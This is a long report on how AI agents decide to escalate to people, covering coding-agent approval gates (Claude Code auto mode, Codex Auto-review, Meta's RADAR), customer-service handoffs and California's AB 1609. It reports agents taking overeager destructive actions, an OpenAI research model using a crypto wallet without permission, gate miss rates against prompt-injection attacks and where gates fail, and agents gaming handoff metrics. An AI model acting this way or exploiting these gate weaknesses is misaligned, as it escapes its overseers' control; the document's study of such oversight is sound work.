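The researchers then fine-tuned each model to repeat its own earlier probability and choose the action that follows from it. With short answers, the shift in probabilities fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. With written reasoning, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the wording was familiar. But when the researchers described costs in a way that never appeared in training, for instance as a bet instead of an insurance premium, the short-answer models still contradicted themselves in 16%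 to 43% of cases.

A shifted estimate does harm only if it crosses a threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. When an automated test fails, the new code may be faulty or the test may just be unreliable. Blaming the test wastes two hours if the code is faulty, withdrawing the code wastes one hour if it is fine, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. If b is the probability that the code is faulty, blaming the test wastes 2b hours on average and withdrawing the code wastes 1 − b hours. To lose the least time, the agent should blame the test when b is below 0.125, withdraw the code when b is above 0.75, and ask in between. If its estimate of b shifts from 0.10 to 0.25, it will ask instead of blaming the test, but a shift from 0.30 to 0.45 has no effect because it would ask at either value.

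Most operators are still safest keeping the stakes out of the prompt that asks for the probability. If the stakes are described in words, operators can correct that probability using past outcomes, then give it to the model in a second step and let it reason about the stakes. This recreates the conditions in which reasoning worked.

None of this improves a model's poor estimate of whether it is right. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied a fixed break-even rule to models that sort technical support requests. In seven setups with a prompted language model, the rule sent every request to a person because the models' confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Yamin and colleagues' training has the same limit, since it teaches a model to act consistently on its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A refund agent that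 wrongly estimates it is right 95% of the time on the hardest requests would consistently decide them without asking for help.

The same training can teach a model to notice when it has no basis for a decision. In half of the cases, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Without reasoning or training, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning on short answers, they did so in 85% to 99.7% of cases. A refund agent with this skill could notice that nobody has set an error cost for a new kind of product, and ask the shop for it before deciding any of those requests.

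## How coding agents decide when to stop and ask

A person can become involved in a coding agent's work in two ways: the agent can stop and ask a question, or a separate approval gate can check each action the agent proposes. Whether the agent asks depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty. A gate also covers actions the agent has no doubts about, but it checks them from outside the agent.

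### When Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on harder tasks, but its questions increased faster. The table gives the most common reasons, which Anthropic had Claude identify from the sessions.

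| Why the agent stops | Share of stops | Why users interrupt | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They have enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They want to take the next step themselves | 7% |
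| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of the agent's stops are about what the user wants, and roughly a quarter are about access or permission. Only about a fifth are requests for facts, so a threshold based on the agent's confidence in its facts would miss most of its reasons for asking.

The increase on harder tasks suggests that the agent can detect some of its own uncertainty, but not that it asks at the right time. If it misread 2% of simple requests and 20% of complex ones, for example, asking twice as often on the complex ones would be far too little. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before acting, may affect the figures.

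New users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving its actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

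An operator who wants to learn an escalation threshold from interruptions needs to know why each one happened. Users supply something the agent lacked in only about a third of interruptions, and these are the most likely to be cases where the agent should have asked. When a user interrupts because they already have enough help, that isn't evidence that the agent should have asked.

### Whether it asks good questions

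Session counts don't show whether a question was useful. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with three deliberately vague versions of each of 750 programming problems: one omitted the goal, one omitted some technical constraints, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. A script played the user and supplied a missing detail when the agent asked about it.

Across 11 coding agents, the share of missing constraints recovered ranged from 38.5% for CodeLlama-70B to 95.1% for GPT5-Coder. GPT5-Coder was also the fastest, recovering a detail after 1.493 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder was the slowest at 2.396. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to how the agents group their questions. GPT5-Coder tends to put several in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks them one at a time. Each message interrupts a developer who has turned to other work, so grouping questions is usually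 less disruptive.

The turn count excludes missing constraints that an agent never recovered, which makes agents that give up early look better than they are. Aider-GPT5 appears efficient at 1.576 turns, but it recovered only 39.6% of the missing constraints.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write programs without asking anything. It got 8.94% of the vague tasks right, compared with 89.02% once it had the missing details. Its success rate was 6.71% for vague terms, 9.76% for missing goals and 10.37% for missing constraints. These percentages match 11, 16 and 17 correct programs out of 164, so the difference between the three types could be chance. The overall gap is real but probably larger than in everyday work. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from real bug reports, the success rate fell by about half, perhaps because an agent can find some of what it needs in the existing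 code.

Every task in ClarEval is ambiguous, and the prompt encouraged the agents to ask questions. The benchmark therefore measures what agents ask and how efficiently they ask it, but it would not penalize an agent that also questioned every clear request.

### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gate that replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. One of its examples comes from Anthropic's log of incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the separate lines of work stored on the user's own computer. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. Under auto mode, the session would go as follows:

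1. Actions on a fixed allowlist, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once because they can't change anything. The user can add narrow rules to this list.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can review and undo them with version control.
3. The deletion is neither of these, so it goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt.
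4. The filter flags the deletion, so the model examines it again and reasons in writing before it decides. The request was vague and the deletion is irreversible, so the model blocks it.
5. The agent receives the denial with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove.
6. If the gate blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in the session, it stops the agent and brings in the user. When the agent is running unattended, the gate ends the process instead.

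Most blocks are therefore not escalations, because the agent usually continues without a person. The gate escalates only when blocks accumulate.

In both stages, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. Anthropic wanted the gate to assess what the agent does without being influenced by the agent's justifications. In tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the gate worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. Giving it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but the gate then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

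### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how the two stages trade one error for the other.

| Test cases | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

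The second stage examines only the actions the filter flags, so it can clear harmless ones but can't catch dangerous ones the filter missed. Both stages' miss rates are rough estimates because they come from only 52 cases. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter, so its 6.6% miss rate may be too low.

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is worth adding if letting a dangerous action through is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If 100 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, that limit falls to about 77 times.

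The cost of a needless block depends on what happens next. If the agent finds another route for five cents, then at the lower rate of danger the second stage is worth using only when a dangerous action costs less than about $39, so the fast filter alone would be better for most serious work. But the filter alone would also interrupt the user more often. A session would reach 20 needless blocks and stop for the user after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. If each needless block costs $3 of a developer's attention, the second stage is worth using for dangerous actions that cost up to about $2,300.

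In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate correctly classified the action as destructive but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the PR's history. Better estimates of whether a command will work would not fix these errors, because they concern what the user has authorised.

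Anthropic has since published other figures, though none is directly comparable with the 17%. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the gate more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The gate then caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught.

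Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two for different work, which weakens the comparison. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flag, which could differ between the modes.

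### Auto-review: a second agent at the boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to request approval to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user.

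In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

The snapshot measures the work saved but not how many approvals were wrong. The researchers relied mainly on synthetic tests to measure those errors. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed malicious instructions hidden in material the agent had read. The second figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. The reviewer would have denied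 at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of complete runs.

To measure needless denials, the researchers gave the reviewer real requests that employees had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. People often approve requests without reading them, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%. The 90.3% is also not evidence that Auto-review catches overeager actions better than auto mode does, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's 52 were real.

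Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, which can push it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job, so its decisions are also easier to test and improve. They caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security and evaluates only actions that would leave the sandbox, so it does not protect against mistakes inside the sandbox, such as a badly written program.

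OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that, unlike Anthropic's, sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. The messages and tool output give the reviewer more evidence about where a file name or address came from, but they also expose it to the agent's account of events, which Anthropic found harmful in its own tests.

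The stopping rules differ too. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. A limit on total denials, such as Anthropic's 20, will eventually stop any long enough session through false alarms alone. Ten denials in 50 reviews are more likely to mean that something is wrong with the task or the gate's policy.

In one published test, Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, ran both gates on the same 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without either gate, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference therefore comes from the models, so the test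 can't show which gate is better designed.

For users who get too many reviews, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow common safe work, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. This suits an agent that often needs access to the same harmless folder, because a fixed rule takes less work than a new judgement every time.

### RADAR: a threshold on risk

A gate can also check finished work. At Meta, a colleague traditionally reviews each code change before it merges into the shared code. In one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. Over the same period, the share of changes that people reviewed within a day fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, RADAR, which can approve and merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer.

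A change written by an AI agent must pass several checks. Fixed rules first exclude certain code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. A statistical model then gives the change a Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely the change is to cause harm such as an outage. Next, a language model reads the change and must rate its confidence that every part is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that fails any check goes to a person. Changes that pass wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

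The risk score comes from a model trained on past changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), an earlier paper on Meta's models, found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code changes predicted risk better than a 34-billion-parameter model trained on code in general. Further training on which changes had proved risky improved the smaller model's predictions again. In one version, described in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), the model answers 0 or 1 to whether a change could cause an outage, and the software calculates the score from how strongly the model favors one token over the other. A separate policy compares this score with a threshold and then blocks the change, requires more review or gives a warning. The operator can therefore move the threshold without retraining the model, as Elkan recommended.

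Meta states its thresholds as percentiles. By default, only the 20% of agent-written changes with the lowest risk scores qualify, and only the lowest 5% of changes written by people. For trusted types of automated change, the lowest 50% qualify. A percentile controls how many changes reach a person, but not how dangerous the riskiest approved change may be. If all kinds of changes became riskier and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the same share would still pass.

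RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta relaxed one threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and the approval rate reached 60.31%. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents occurred at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR selects the safest changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time as the threshold.

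The ratios are even less informative about whether relaxing the threshold was wise, which depends on the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles that people used to review. The ratios combine these with safer changes that already qualified, so incidents could rise markedly in the new group while the overall rate stayed low. Meta could test this by sending a random sample of the newly eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing their results with those of similar changes that RADAR merged alone.

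### What the systems learn and what people set

Of these systems, RADAR makes the most direct use of logged outcomes. Besides the risk score, it tracks the record of each runbook, a saved set of instructions for an agent to make one type of change, such as removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reversals and rejections, and produced a minimum number of merged changes. RADAR can therefore treat identical changes differently if their runbooks have different records.

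This rule gives each type of change its own standard, but a clean record can come from luck. A runbook that has made 300 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 1%. Meta limits the damage with a daily cap for each runbook, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes.

| System | What outcomes or logs influence | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's own questions | Anthropic trains the model to ask about ambiguous tasks, but does not describe the data | Product features such as Plan Mode |
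| Auto mode | Staff use past incidents to test and tune the gate | The allowlist, block rules, exceptions and stopping limits |
| Auto-review | Staff monitor denials, user overrides and delays | The sandbox, review policy and stopping limits |
| RADAR | The risk score and each runbook's track record | Risk thresholds, exclusions, daily caps and the 8-out-of-10 rule |

In the two gates for single actions, feedback goes through people before it changes the rules. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs of approval decisions and blocked network requests that help staff find where the rules need adjustment. No published account of either gate describes a threshold that updates itself from these logs. Leaving the updates to people is sensible while most labels are approvals that users gave with little attention.

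Hand-written policies are also spreading in code review. With Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a project's owners use a file to set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve them. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from PyTorch maintainers through an open-source system based on RADAR.

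None of these systems derives its threshold from explicit estimates of how bad each of the two errors is. RADAR could do so most easily because it already has a numerical score and a record of incidents. Meta would still need to estimate the actual incident rate at each score, the harm from an incident and the effort a review takes.

### The agent's own judgement or a separate gate

A gate can't replace questions about what the user wants. In the earlier example, a user told a travel agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat. A gate that compared the cancellation with the request would allow it, because the user had asked for it. But the agent had not yet checked for window seats. It could have noticed this and asked before cancelling, while a gate that judged one action at a time would probably have missed it. A gate also can't replace the 35% of Claude Code's stops that offer the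 user a choice between approaches, since every option may be safe and permitted.

Asking early also saves work. A gate checks an action when it is ready to run, and by then the agent may have spent an hour on the wrong approach. RADAR, for example, sends a change to a person after the agent has finished writing it.

The gate's advantage is that it checks actions the agent would never question. For example, a fixed rule against using unapproved credentials would cover cases like that of the OpenAI research model that used a crypto wallet without permission. Before each action it covers, a gate also raises the question of whether to proceed, and Pochampally's models held back more often when asked that directly.

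A gate is also easier to test than the agent's own decisions to ask. An operator can run the same set of recorded actions through the gate after every update and count both unnecessary stops and missed ones. Testing when the agent itself asks requires running whole tasks with a user who can answer, and a small change in the prompt may alter the results.

It is sensible to let the agent ask about preferences and missing facts, and to use a gate for limits on authority and for actions that nobody can undo. Irreversible actions may be few enough for a person to approve each one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions on its developer platform were irreversible, or 80 in every 10,000. That is more than the three interruptions in OpenAI's snapshot but far fewer than the 720 under manual approval. The estimate comes from a model's classification of each action,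 so an operator should check it against the agent's actual work before relying on it.

Using both mechanisms reduces errors less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If the agent's questions prevented half of its overeager actions and the gate missed 17% of the rest, 8.5% would get through. But this assumes that the gate works as well on the actions the agent fails to question as on other overeager actions. Auto mode's misses mostly involve words from the user that resemble permission. The agent reads the same words and is least likely to ask in those cases, so the true share could be well above 8.5%. An operator can measure the overlap by running recorded tasks in a test environment with the gate switched off, identifying the harmful actions the agent took without asking, and checking how many of them the gate would have allowed.

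## How customer-service agents hand over to people

When a customer-service agent escalates, it has to consider both the customer, who wants the problem solved, and the employee, who has to take over a conversation partway through. If it escalates too late, the customer may already be angry, even if the employee knows the right answer.

### One refund conversation

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and describes a chat about a refund. A customer had paid 653 but got back only 598. The agent first guessed that the question was about a closed transaction. After the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, the agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer asked where the money was. A person then took over, found that the customer had not claimed back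 a service fee, and offered to refund the rest.

A typical system checks each message for two kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger fires on a stated condition, such as a request for a person, a regulated subject or a sum above a limit. This customer never asked for a person, and most limits would be higher than the missing 55. A learned trigger fires when a model estimates that the conversation is going badly, because the agent's confidence is low, its answers keep failing or the customer sounds frustrated. Taobao has two learned triggers, one for requests beyond the standard issues the agent can handle and one for frustration or doubt in the customer's wording. A human supervisor can also take over before either fires.

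The employee then needs to know what has happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on five things: the original request word for word, a summary of what the agent did and what failed, the reason for escalating, the saved state of the task, and a suggested next step. In the Taobao chat, the most important fact was that 55 was missing and nobody had explained why. An agent that had just told the customer there was no problem might leave this out of its summary, so the employee should see the customer's own words too.

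Commercial products pass on much of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant variables, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The vendors advertise these features, none of which checks whether the employee has understood the case.

### Triggers that should not depend on confidence

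Refund limits and rules about regulated subjects apply however confident the agent is, because they limit its authority. The agent's confidence also doesn't show whether a customer who asks for a person would accept an answer from a machine.

A confidence threshold would also fail when the agent is confidently wrong. In that case, the agent won't escalate on its own, so the customer's request for a person may be the only way to get the error corrected.

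Software still has to recognise when a fixed trigger applies. A customer who writes "Is anyone there?" may be asking for a person or may just be impatient. A button for requesting a person removes the doubt, and it is sensible to treat unclear messages as requests. UiPath's *Escalations*, the documentation for an agent-building platform, tells developers to describe in a prompt when the agent should escalate. That works for conditions that are hard to define exactly, but it is safer to enforce a refund limit in ordinary code outside the model.

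### Predicting when to transfer

*Time to Transfer* (2020) defined a prediction problem called machine-human chatting handoff. A model follows a conversation, predicts when the chatbot is likely to fail or the user is likely to get upset, and transfers the conversation to a person. A follow-up, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction* (2021), predicted the handoff and the customer's satisfaction together, because a customer who stays with a failing chatbot may cancel the purchase and leave a bad rating.

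More recent systems learn from employees at work. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the company T-Tech. A model first learns to imitate employees' recorded clicks and messages. It then proposes actions, and employees accept or correct the important ones, such as sending a message or closing a chat. A second model, the critic, learns from these responses to estimate whether a proposed action is correct. The system carries out an important action only if the critic's score reaches a threshold. Otherwise an employee takes over, and the system continues from where the employee leaves off.

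The company sets the threshold so that employees would accept a target share, for example 90%, of the actions that pass it. In a test, the system completed 45% of sessions on its own and reduced employees' active time per customer to 139 seconds, compared with 227 seconds for employees working without it. Blind reviews found no significant difference in how correctly the cases were resolved.

However, employees' corrections are an imperfect guide to errors. In an analysis of 9,370 rejected suggestions, 37.2% of the rejections were attributed to personal preference or optional steps. Employees accepted 86.7% of the clicks the model proposed. If the same share of rejected clicks were matters of preference, about 92% of the proposed clicks were correct, and a 90% target based on acceptance would be too strict. Careless acceptances inflate the acceptance rate, so the company would need to review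 samples of both accepted and rejected clicks.

The Taobao experiment shows how much the timing of a transfer can matter. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise the agent on standard issues, which made up about 6% of the 680,676 chats. Wang and colleagues then matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table shows the differences.

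| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

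(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of length directly as percentages, which exaggerates the time saved when the agent finished alone as 64.6%. The table converts them.)

Transfers for frustration came late in the chat, and the workers who took over put in less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 10.0 messages and 58% after a transfer for a technical reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these conversations could not be saved. The comparison probably overstates the harm of a late transfer, because chats were matched on how they began and the frustration group contains only chats that later went badly.

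Late transfers also explain only a small part of the fall in ratings. Weighted by group size, ratings fell by about 0.45 points in total, and two thirds of that fall came from chats the agent finished alone. Those customers came back no more often than customers served by people, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well, but they liked the service less. This is a good reason to transfer anyone who asks for a person, even when the agent is likely to be right.

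Frustration is also hard to judge. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) presents an agent that questions customers and directs them to the right help. In the paper, automated and human ratings of subjective qualities such as frustration and empathy agreed only about 60% of the time. More than 90% of the agent's handoffs were appropriate (precision), and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one (recall), but it could still miss almost one in ten customers who needed a person. Repeated failure is a more useful early sign than frustration, since the Taobao customer had corrected the agent's first guess well before asking where the money was.

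### Benchmarks with a transfer action

*τ-bench* (2024) and its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), test agents that talk to a user, follow a company's policy and use its tools. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains and tests agents on such tasks, reports 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in the first benchmark and 114 additional telecom tasks in the second. The telecom agent has a tool for transferring the user to a person, but its policy permits this only if the request is outside the scope of the agent's actions, and requires the agent to try its best to resolve the issue first.

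Each retail and airline task has a single correct outcome. If an agent transfers a customer whose order it should have changed, the order stays unchanged and the agent fails the task. This catches needless transfers, but a written policy determines the correct decision, regardless of how bad a needless transfer or a missed one would be. The telecom policy also has no separate rule for a customer who simply prefers to talk to a person.

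*SCOPE* (2026) includes a more direct test of escalation. The test checks whether a transfer was warranted, based on the whole conversation, and whether one took place, based on the agent's last reply. The agent passes if the two answers match. Giving the customer a phone number or a general support page does not count as a transfer. The test gives unnecessary and missed transfers equal weight, so a company would still have to adjust the weights to reflect its own costs.

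### What a closed conversation counts

Companies often judge an agent by the share of conversations it closes without a person, also called the deflection or automation rate. Suppose the refund agent hands over 100 of 1,000 conversations, so its rate is 90%. If it instead sends those 100 customers a useless standard reply, and 60 give up and 40 insist on a person, its rate rises to 96%.

Even companies that deploy agents carefully can count a session as a success when the customer just stops replying. T-Tech's 45% figure includes sessions in which the customer did not reply before a time limit, and any later message starts a new session. Some of these customers had what they needed, but others may have given up.

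*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider set of measures for another T-Tech agent, which answers questions about rewards for inviting friends. The company compared the agent with an older scripted bot over eight days, with about 17,600 conversations in each group.

| Measure | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
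| Customer asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The rise in closed conversations probably reflects a real improvement, because repeat contact and errors both fell. But the rise is larger than the number of additional problems solved. Per 1,000 conversations, the new agent closed 175 more without a person, but only 29 fewer led to repeat contact within five days. The gap in repeat contact was 52 after 48 hours, so some customers may have come back later. The difference in satisfaction could be due to chance, and fewer than one in ten customers gave a score after talking to the new agent.

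Counting repeat contacts misses customers who give up for good. It can also include new problems, so reopened cases are a more specific sign that an answer failed. A satisfaction survey sent a week later would reach customers after the refund should have arrived, when they know whether the agent's promise was true. A company needs more than one measure, since the Taobao agent looked as good as people on repeat contact but much worse on satisfaction.

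Counting offers of help can also mislead. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an online test in which a new version of an assistant offered to connect users to a person in 2.49% of its replies, down from 9.56%. The rate of actual handoffs fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. The new version mostly stopped making offers that didn't result in a handoff, so the drop in offers is a poor measure of how much work employees saved.

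An agent can also hand over too readily. The engineer Pan, in *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue*, argues that if a wrong answer lowers an agent's score and a handover does not, handing over becomes its easiest choice. Pan gives no data, but this follows from the same comparison of penalties that sets an escalation threshold. Pan proposes recording whether employees resolve each handed-over case quickly or slowly. A case that takes an employee 30 seconds because the agent has gathered the facts otherwise counts as one escalation, the same as a case that takes 20 minutes.

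Pan also suggests labelling a handover as necessary only if the employee used authority or information the agent lacked. That helps a company find permissions and documents the agent needs, but it is too narrow for setting a threshold. A case can also need better judgement, and a customer may just want to talk to a person.

How a company pays for its agent affects these choices too. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Zendesk therefore earns more when fewer conversations reach a person. A client should agree with the vendor in advance on what counts as resolved, and check a sample of conversations.

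### Reusing past handovers

After a handover, an agent might reuse the employee's answer in later cases. According to UiPath's documentation, its platform can store the resolution of an escalation and apply it automatically to a comparable case. The documentation gives no error rates, and accuracy will depend largely on which cases count as comparable. For example, if an employee grants a late refund because the customer was in hospital, but the system stores only the decision, the agent may start granting late refunds to everyone. Because those cases no longer reach an employee, the company may not notice the mistake.

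Even a correct answer from an employee can be impossible for the agent to reuse, because employees often see records the agent can't. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from 2,760 employee replies against the agent's documents and customer records. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, and about half of the rest involved missing or incomplete customer records. When the researchers removed the unsupported claims and trained a model on the rewritten replies, it addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on examples from a stronger AI model.

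The unsupported claims were more useful for showing what the agent lacked. Editors and developers used them to add missing rules to the agent's documents and improve its access to records. These fixes remove a cause of escalation without changing the threshold. For example, if refund reviewers keep looking up the courier's delivery record, the shop can give the agent access to it.

Reviews of an agent's answers can also provide rules for training it. Professional assessors examined 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into checks, such as whether the agent had confused the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. They used ten of these checks as penalties in training, instead of a more general score for following the rules. The share of cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and the share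 of its written answers with unsupported or rule-breaking content fell from 12.3% to 8.1%.

When Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 employee corrections to their training data, accuracy on hard cases like the rejected ones rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. The model was still wrong on about three quarters of the hard cases, so most of them would still need a person.

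### California's right to reach a person

From January 1, 2027, some companies will no longer be allowed to let a threshold decide whether a customer who asks for a person gets one. The law described in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States when they serve California residents. During regular business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person wherever it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits under 15 minutes each and one hour in total.

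The 15-minute deadline does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, business-to-business lines, and certain telephone and water services that already comply with state rules. It excuses failures caused by emergencies or events outside the company's control. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later violation. Reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance count as a good-faith effort, so a single missed deadline need not be a violation.

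An early version of the bill set the limit at five minutes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), labour unions supported the bill because chatbots often get stuck in loops, while the industry group InternetWorks objected to one set of rules for very different services. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked whether any live representative would satisfy the deadline or only one able to resolve the issue. The final text requires a person who provides customer service or support for the company, but does not require that person to be able to solve the problem. A company might therefore meet the deadline by connecting a customer to someone who cannot approve a refund.

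A company covered by the law can still use a learned threshold to decide when to escalate for customers who haven't asked for a person. Once a customer asks, the agent can prepare a summary or find the right employee, but it can't make the customer try another automated answer first if that would use up the 15 minutes. An agent that followed the telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* exactly could break this rule, because it would keep trying to resolve the issue itself.

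Routing also has to be reliable. UiPath lets a model choose who receives an escalation, but the task stays unassigned if the model finds no valid recipient. UiPath recommends a fixed recipient when routing must be guaranteed. This is the safer choice for a request with a legal deadline.

Customers' requests for a person should also have their own label in the agent's log. Without it, nearly all such requests about easy refunds would look like unneeded escalations, and the agent would learn to resist them.

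The right also leaves less staff time for the escalations the agent chooses. Suppose the law covers the refund shop, whose reviewer has time for 60 cases per 1,000 requests. If 40 customers with easy refunds ask for a person, the reviewer can take only 20 of the 100 hardest requests instead of 60, and the shop's total cost rises from $1,620 to $1,956. Raising the agent's threshold would not help, because the reviewer does not have time for all the cases the agent already escalates.

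## Checking that a threshold still holds when conditions change

An operator fits a threshold to past cases but uses it on new ones. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on the error rate, even for an agent whose confidence is badly calibrated, but only if conditions have not changed in between. Such a change may not be visible in the agent's log.

### A guarantee from 400 past cases

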